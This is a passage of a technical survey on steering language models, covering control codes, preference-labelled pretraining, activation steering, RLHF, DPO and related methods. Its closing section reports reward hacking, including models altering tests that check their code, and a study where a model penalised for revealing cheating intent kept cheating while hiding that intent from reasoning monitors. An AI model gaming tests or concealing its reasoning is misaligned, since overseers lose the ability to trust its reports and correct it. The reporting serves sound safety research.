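*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, points out that prompt tuning is comparable to full fine-tuning only at around 10 billion parameters, and that the extra positions add computation whenever the model runs. T5 also needed more training before it was frozen. Its developers had trained it to fill gaps marked by special tokens, and with that version some mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks. Lester's group first had to train it to continue ordinary text,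 for a tenth as many steps as its original training. They did this only once for all tasks, but the need for it shows that a prompt can only bring out behaviour that earlier training has made available.

Soft prompts are also hard to inspect, whereas a developer can read and understand a written instruction. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector and found clusters of related words, such as variants of "technology", but the sequences as a whole made little sense.

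### CTRL and its control codes

CTRL, which Weng files under fine-tuning, belongs here because its users steer it by what they put at the start of the input. Keskar and colleagues trained it from scratch, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of text from sources including Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, news and 45 Reddit forums. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a control code naming the source at the start of each. The model then learns the probability of a text given its code $c$:

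$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The model trains on the ordinary objective, with the code added to its input as one extra token. Because the code comes first, it influences even the first word, and a user can generate text from the code alone.

CTRL can continue the same opening very differently depending on the code it is given. Given "A knife" and the code for horror, it wrote "A knife handle pulled through the open hole in the front". With the code for reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. Web addresses also worked as codes, since many training texts began with their source address. Keskar's group made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

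Weng's first criticism of CTRL is that giving every text in a dataset the same label "feels quite constrained", and her second is that users cannot specify what CTRL should avoid, such as toxic language. The first is fair for sources like Wikipedia, which had a single code, but it leaves out the finer controls. For example, a user could get a complaint by adding a rating of 1.0 to the reviews code, or a recommendation by adding 5.0. The second is more serious, because a code makes the model produce text like the text that followed it in training, including its faults, and CTRL had no code that marked text as bad.

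Weng also expected that developers could avoid training from scratch by fine-tuning an existing model on a small labelled dataset, in the same way as CTRL. She wrote that this should "work out well too", though experiments would be needed to find out how much data it would take.

### Testing Weng's expectation

The small model inside GeDi was already close to what Weng had in mind, since Krause's group had fine-tuned it on labelled film reviews. It tended to turn other texts into film reviews, which shows that a model can learn a dataset's subject matter along with the property the developer wanted.

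Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels on a larger scale and in a way that addresses both of Weng's criticisms of CTRL. They used a classifier to score each sentence in the training data for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" label before it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and to generate new text they prompted the model with the "good" label. Labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

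Korbak's group trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Labelling reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on most language tests, though not on writing code. Deleting the bad text reduced ability more than labelling did on two of the three tasks the group tried.

Most of those experiments labelled the data from the beginning of training, so they do not test Weng's claim. In one set that comes closer, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used labels only for the rest. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, explains that they had to add the two labels to the existing model's vocabulary. They started each label's embedding near the average of all the others.

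Adding labels only later in training worked, but less well than labelling throughout. On a test of how much personal information the models produced, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the last half of training and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The gap was wider when another model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information. The model with labels from the start did as badly after ten rounds of this search as the fine-tuned model did after one.

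These results support Weng's view that an existing model can learn control codes. They don't show that a small dataset is enough, because even the shortest of these runs used about 300 million tokens. Labelling that much text was possible only because a classifier did it, and a developer who wants an unusual style may not have a classifier for it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a related claim with a larger model (1.7 billion parameters). They inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful training text, so that the model learned to predict the tag where text was turning harmful. During generation, their version of beam search looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the tag. The tag thus marks what to avoid, which CTRL's codes could not do.

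To see whether the protection would last, Maini's group trained the models further on harmless maths problems and then gave them harmful requests. The model with tags in its original training complied with about 8% of them, and a model with tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of early tags. The 8% figure matches the result for the full system, which was also trained on rewritten harmful texts, refusals and moral lessons, while the other model had standard original training. Those changes to the data cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0% without any tags, so the tags and the search account for at most the remaining fall from 20.0% to about 8%. The study helps show whether the effects of late labels last, but it doesn't address Weng's question of how little labelled data a developer needs to control topic or style.

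Both groups found that removing bad text was not the best approach. In Maini's experiment, a model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, more than a model trained on everything.

### Prompts compared with activation steering

By 2025 developers could ask a model for a topic in plain words, or use a vector to push its internal state towards that topic. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on 500 steering targets. The model must answer an ordinary instruction and work in a given concept. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the answer expresses the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency.

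Prompting has been hard to beat on this test. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method that scored 0.28 to 0.32 points higher than the best earlier activation method, a gain of 48% to 70%, but still lower than prompting. The method did better than prompting on three other tests, of truthfulness, personality and emotion, with all three models in the study. Plain instructions may work better for getting a model to bring up a subject than for changing how it behaves.

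*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that learns to imitate the changes a prompt makes inside the model. With Google's Gemma 2 models, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, it outperformed prompting on parts of AxBench. It did so by expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant, a trade-off similar to PPLM's. In a separate test, combining prompts with activation steering made models follow instructions more accurately than prompts alone, although some of the models became less coherent.

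AxBench also showed that sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal state into many separate features, steered worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. With a better way of choosing and labelling the features, they brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters.

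The choice of targets limits what we can conclude from these scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and that its test prompts were not designed for those concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction-following. A method could score well and still make a model less safe or less accurate.

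### Weng's later view of prompting

Plain instructions became far more useful after developers began using human feedback to train models to follow them. In March 2023, Weng wrote that the goal of prompt engineering is at its core about "alignment and model steerability". She later took a similar view of attacks on models.

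## Training the model towards preferred text

Fine-tuning builds a preference into the model's weights, so the trained model generates text as fast as before, without running a second model. Training can also use a judgement of the finished text, whereas GeDi has to score each word as it appears. In a children's story, GeDi would probably give "knife" a low score in "The bear reached for the knife", even if the next sentence shows the bear spreading honey on toast. A quality like the accuracy of a summary is often hard to judge until the text is complete.

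To train a model towards preferred text, developers need access to its weights and usually a new training run for each new preference. They also need a way to score which texts are better.

### Automatic scores

The earliest work of this kind that Weng describes scored outputs with simple programs. Researchers trained translation models to raise BLEU and summarisation models to raise ROUGE, both word-overlap scores. A reason Weng gives for training on whole outputs is that errors can accumulate during generation, when the model has to continue its own text. In ordinary training, it always sees the correct preceding text.

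A word-overlap score has no gradient that could show how to change the weights. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial and error: the model writes something, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Weng gives the loss that Romain Paulus and colleagues (2017) used for summaries:

$$L = \left(R(\hat{y}) - R(y^s)\right) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

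Here $x$ is the article, $y^s$ is a summary sampled from the model, $\hat{y}$ is the summary produced by greedy search, and $R$ is the ROUGE score. If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, the bracket is negative, and training lowers the loss by making the sampled summary more likely. If it scores lower, training makes it less likely.

Weng turns to human judgements because overlap scores such as ROUGE do not always track quality as people see it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. When people compared two summaries from models with ordinary fine-tuning, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from better models, trained on human feedback, the match rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

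### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the overlap score with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. The language model writes four continuations of a passage, and a person picks the best.
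2. Developers train the reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, to predict these choices.
3. They train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Ziegler's group asked for choices because people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores. If a person picks continuation $y_b$ for passage $x$, the reward model's loss is

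$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

This is the softmax again, applied to whole texts. If all four continuations have the same reward $r$, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen continuation's reward is 2 points higher than each of the others, the probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34.

The third step uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It compares the reward of each output with an estimate of what the model usually gets, adjusts the probabilities to match, and limits how far they can move in one update. The quantity it maximises is

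$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the original model and $\pi$ the one in training. Averaged over the outputs of $\pi$, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge. It also keeps the text coherent, since Ziegler's group asked people to judge only style. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

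Training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with 5,000 human comparisons produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. They also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one trained with an automatic classifier of product reviews instead of human comparisons.

The training worked less well for summaries, even with 60,000 comparisons. The trained model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, with 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate compared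 with 8 of 30 from ordinary fine-tuning.

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into labelling. They trained labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches so they could check quality between rounds. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The task was also simpler because each comparison had two summaries instead of four.

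The group collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large with ordinary fine-tuning. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for their greater length. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

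That comparison doesn't control for human effort. The labelling took thousands of hours, and Stiennon's group could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality written summaries for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the advantage may come from the amount of effort rather than from having people compare summaries.

### The target that training shares with guided decoding

The penalised objective has an exact optimum. Leaving out the prompt and writing $R(x)$ for the reward model's score of a whole text $x$, training maximises

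$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x) R(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $R(x) = \beta \log e^{R(x)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}}$$

Now let $Z$ be the sum of $p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$ over all texts, and define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

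The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible model for this objective.

Suppose the bear story has only two possible endings, a frightening one with probability 0.8 and reward 0, and a gentle one with probability 0.2 and reward 1.

| Ending | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
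| Gentle | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

At $\beta = 1$, leaving the model unchanged gives an objective of 0.20, and the optimum gives 0.30. Always writing the gentle ending would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Without the penalty, that policy would be the best one.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), this result connects training with guided decoding. Suppose the reward is $R(x) = \beta \log p(a \mid x)$, where $p(a \mid x)$ comes from an attribute model. Then $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ is just $p(a \mid x)$, and

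$$\pi^*(x) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

PPLM and GeDi target this distribution. Training is meant to find weights that reproduce it, while guided decoding is meant to sample from it without changing the weights.

A program could even reach the optimum for the bear story without training. The base model would write an ending, and the program would keep every gentle one and keep a frightening one with probability 0.37. At $\beta = 1$ this gives the same 0.60 and 0.40, but the model has to write about two drafts for each one kept. At $\beta = 0.5$ it has to write more than three. Training does this kind of extra computation before the model is used.

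Korbak and colleagues also use the result to distinguish two kinds of failure, a wrong target and a method that doesn't reach its target. PPLM and GeDi can miss the target because they work token by token with approximate scores. Training can miss it too. Ziegler's group could calculate the optimum for one artificial reward, and found that their model was still well short of it after training on 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

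### Setting the share of outputs with a property

A reward for each text can't easily express a preference about all the texts together, such as that half of a model's biographies should be about women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, deal with such preferences by stating the wanted average directly. Their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), looks for the distribution that meets the condition and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model. The solution has a familiar form:

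$$P(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\lambda \phi(x)}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 if not. The difference from RLHF is that a program works out the strength $\lambda$ from the wanted share. The model in their test, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, $e^\lambda$ has to be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so $\lambda$ is about 2.5.

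The second stage trains a model to match this target. The trained model reached 35.6%, a large improvement but well short of half. With four conditions at once, the share of biographies about science rose from 1.5% to 20.3% (the target was 40%), and the share about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% (the target was 10%). Most of the shortfall probably comes from the training, since $\lambda$ is calculated directly.

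Khalifa and colleagues also compared GDC with Ziegler's method on 17 simpler tasks, such as including a given word or writing positively. Ziegler's method met the condition slightly more often, but its outputs were less varied. In one test of very positive text, two passages made up about 80% of 10,000 outputs, and one began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" This repetition shows that training had not reached the optimum of the penalised objective. Every text that met the condition earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept their relative probabilities unchanged.

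Part of the explanation may be the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which rises only modestly when the model leaves out many of the texts in the target. GDC minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which becomes very large if the model leaves out any of them. *Nested Human-in-the-Loop Reward Learning for Few-shot Language Model Control* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) later combined control over shares with human feedback and reported better results than earlier methods.

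### Training against unwanted tokens

Unlikelihood training, a later addition to Weng's post, needs no reward model. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced it to reduce repetition. At each position, developers list a set $C$ of unwanted tokens, such as those that have already appeared, and add a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

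With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes a second version, in which the model writes a continuation and training penalises the tokens in repeated phrases. The method therefore lets developers specify what a model should avoid, which Weng had found missing in CTRL, but only if they can list the unwanted tokens.

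### How training compares with guided decoding

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared both routes on the same tests. Its method combines reinforcement learning with control codes. The model writes continuations, a program sorts them by reward into five equal groups, and the model trains on all of them, each with its group's label in front. To generate text, developers use the best group's label. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original GPT-2.

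The toxicity columns show the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, the same measure used in Liu's test. The last column shows the share of positive continuations after negative openings.

| System | Where control acts | Toxic, web openings | Toxic, story openings | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0% |
| PPLM | Decoding | 0.518 | 0.590 | 8.7% |
| GeDi | Decoding | 0.217 | 0.050 | 26.8% |
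| DExperts | Decoding | 0.128 | 0.156 | 36.4% |
| PPO | Training | 0.044 | 0.048 | 43.1% |
| Quark | Training | 0.035 | 0.018 | 46.6% |

The trained models do better, but the test is biased towards them. Lu's group trained PPO and Quark on scores from the same automatic raters that later graded them, and took the 85,000 training openings from the same collections as the web and sentiment tests. On story openings, which neither model had trained on, GeDi did about as well as PPO.

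Human raters saw much smaller differences. They judged Quark less toxic than DExperts on 14% of openings from web text, and DExperts less toxic on 10%. Quark and PPO tied at 12%. The gap between Quark and DExperts was larger for positive sentiment, at 32% to 18%.

Lu and colleagues also report that training preserved fluency far better, with a perplexity of 12.47 for Quark against 32.41 for DExperts. These figures are probably not comparable, because Lu's group copied the DExperts result from Liu's paper. That paper reports a perplexity of 25.45 for plain GPT-2 on this test, while the Quark paper reports 11.31. Human ratings of fluency are a safer guide, and they favoured Quark by 26% to 21%.

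In a separate test on Wikipedia text, Lu's group found that combining unlikelihood training with Quark reduced repetition more than either did alone. With greedy search, 69% of the word pairs that GPT-2 generated were repeats. Unlikelihood training reduced this to 24%, Quark to 40%, and the combination to 19%.

### From the survey to alignment training

Some readers came to Weng's post through an interest in alignment. In a March 2023 recommendation collected by the site upcarta, Pan Lu calls the post excellent, tags it with ChatGPT, and mentions the need for models to "better reflect human intentions".

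In the part of the survey on human preferences, Weng describes the comparisons, the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, which are the main parts of the method that OpenAI used a year later for InstructGPT. She also argues that learning a reward from people brings the measured score closer to the qualities that developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, cites Stiennon's group for its technique. Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three OpenAI papers, and Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, was the second author of the summarisation paper.

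InstructGPT differed from the work of Ziegler's group mainly in what people judged. Ziegler's group trained a separate model for each style or summarisation task, while InstructGPT started from GPT-3 and learned from comparisons of answers to a broad range of written instructions, including some that customers had sent to OpenAI. Its labellers found that it followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than GPT-3. The training therefore also improved control through prompts, and a user who wanted a gentle story could ask for one.

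The label fits the rest of the survey less well, because PPLM, GeDi and soft prompts were alternatives to this kind of training, and InstructGPT did not grow out of them. In October 2023, Weng wrote that her team at OpenAI had put a lot of effort into building safe default behaviour into its models, for example through RLHF.

Later methods changed the procedure but kept much of the mathematics. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the model itself:

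$$R(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

When developers put this expression into the loss for a pair of answers to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels, so they can train on comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely on rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct maths answers. DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the formula for the optimum to simulate reinforcement learning for agents that developers can't retrain.

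### Exploiting the reward

The main objection to this approach is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what people wanted. Stiennon's group demonstrated this by training a series of models with progressively weaker KL penalties. People liked the summaries more at first, but with further training their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising. The group's reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

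A KL penalty limits this problem but penalises good and bad changes alike. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, for the same distance from the original model, the penalty yields a higher score on the reward model but no more of what people want. It adds that stopping training early often works about as well. A bug at OpenAI showed another limit. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty while Ziegler's group were asleep, and by morning the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. Labellers had given such text very low ratings, so the reversed reward favoured it.

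Weng returned to the subject in November 2024 with a long post on reward hacking, which she called a critical practical challenge now that RLHF had become the standard method of alignment training. She gave the example of models that alter the tests meant to check their code.

Developers can also hide the problem from themselves by penalising its signs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing the intention. Baker's group recommend that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, because it may remove the evidence they need to notice misbehaviour.
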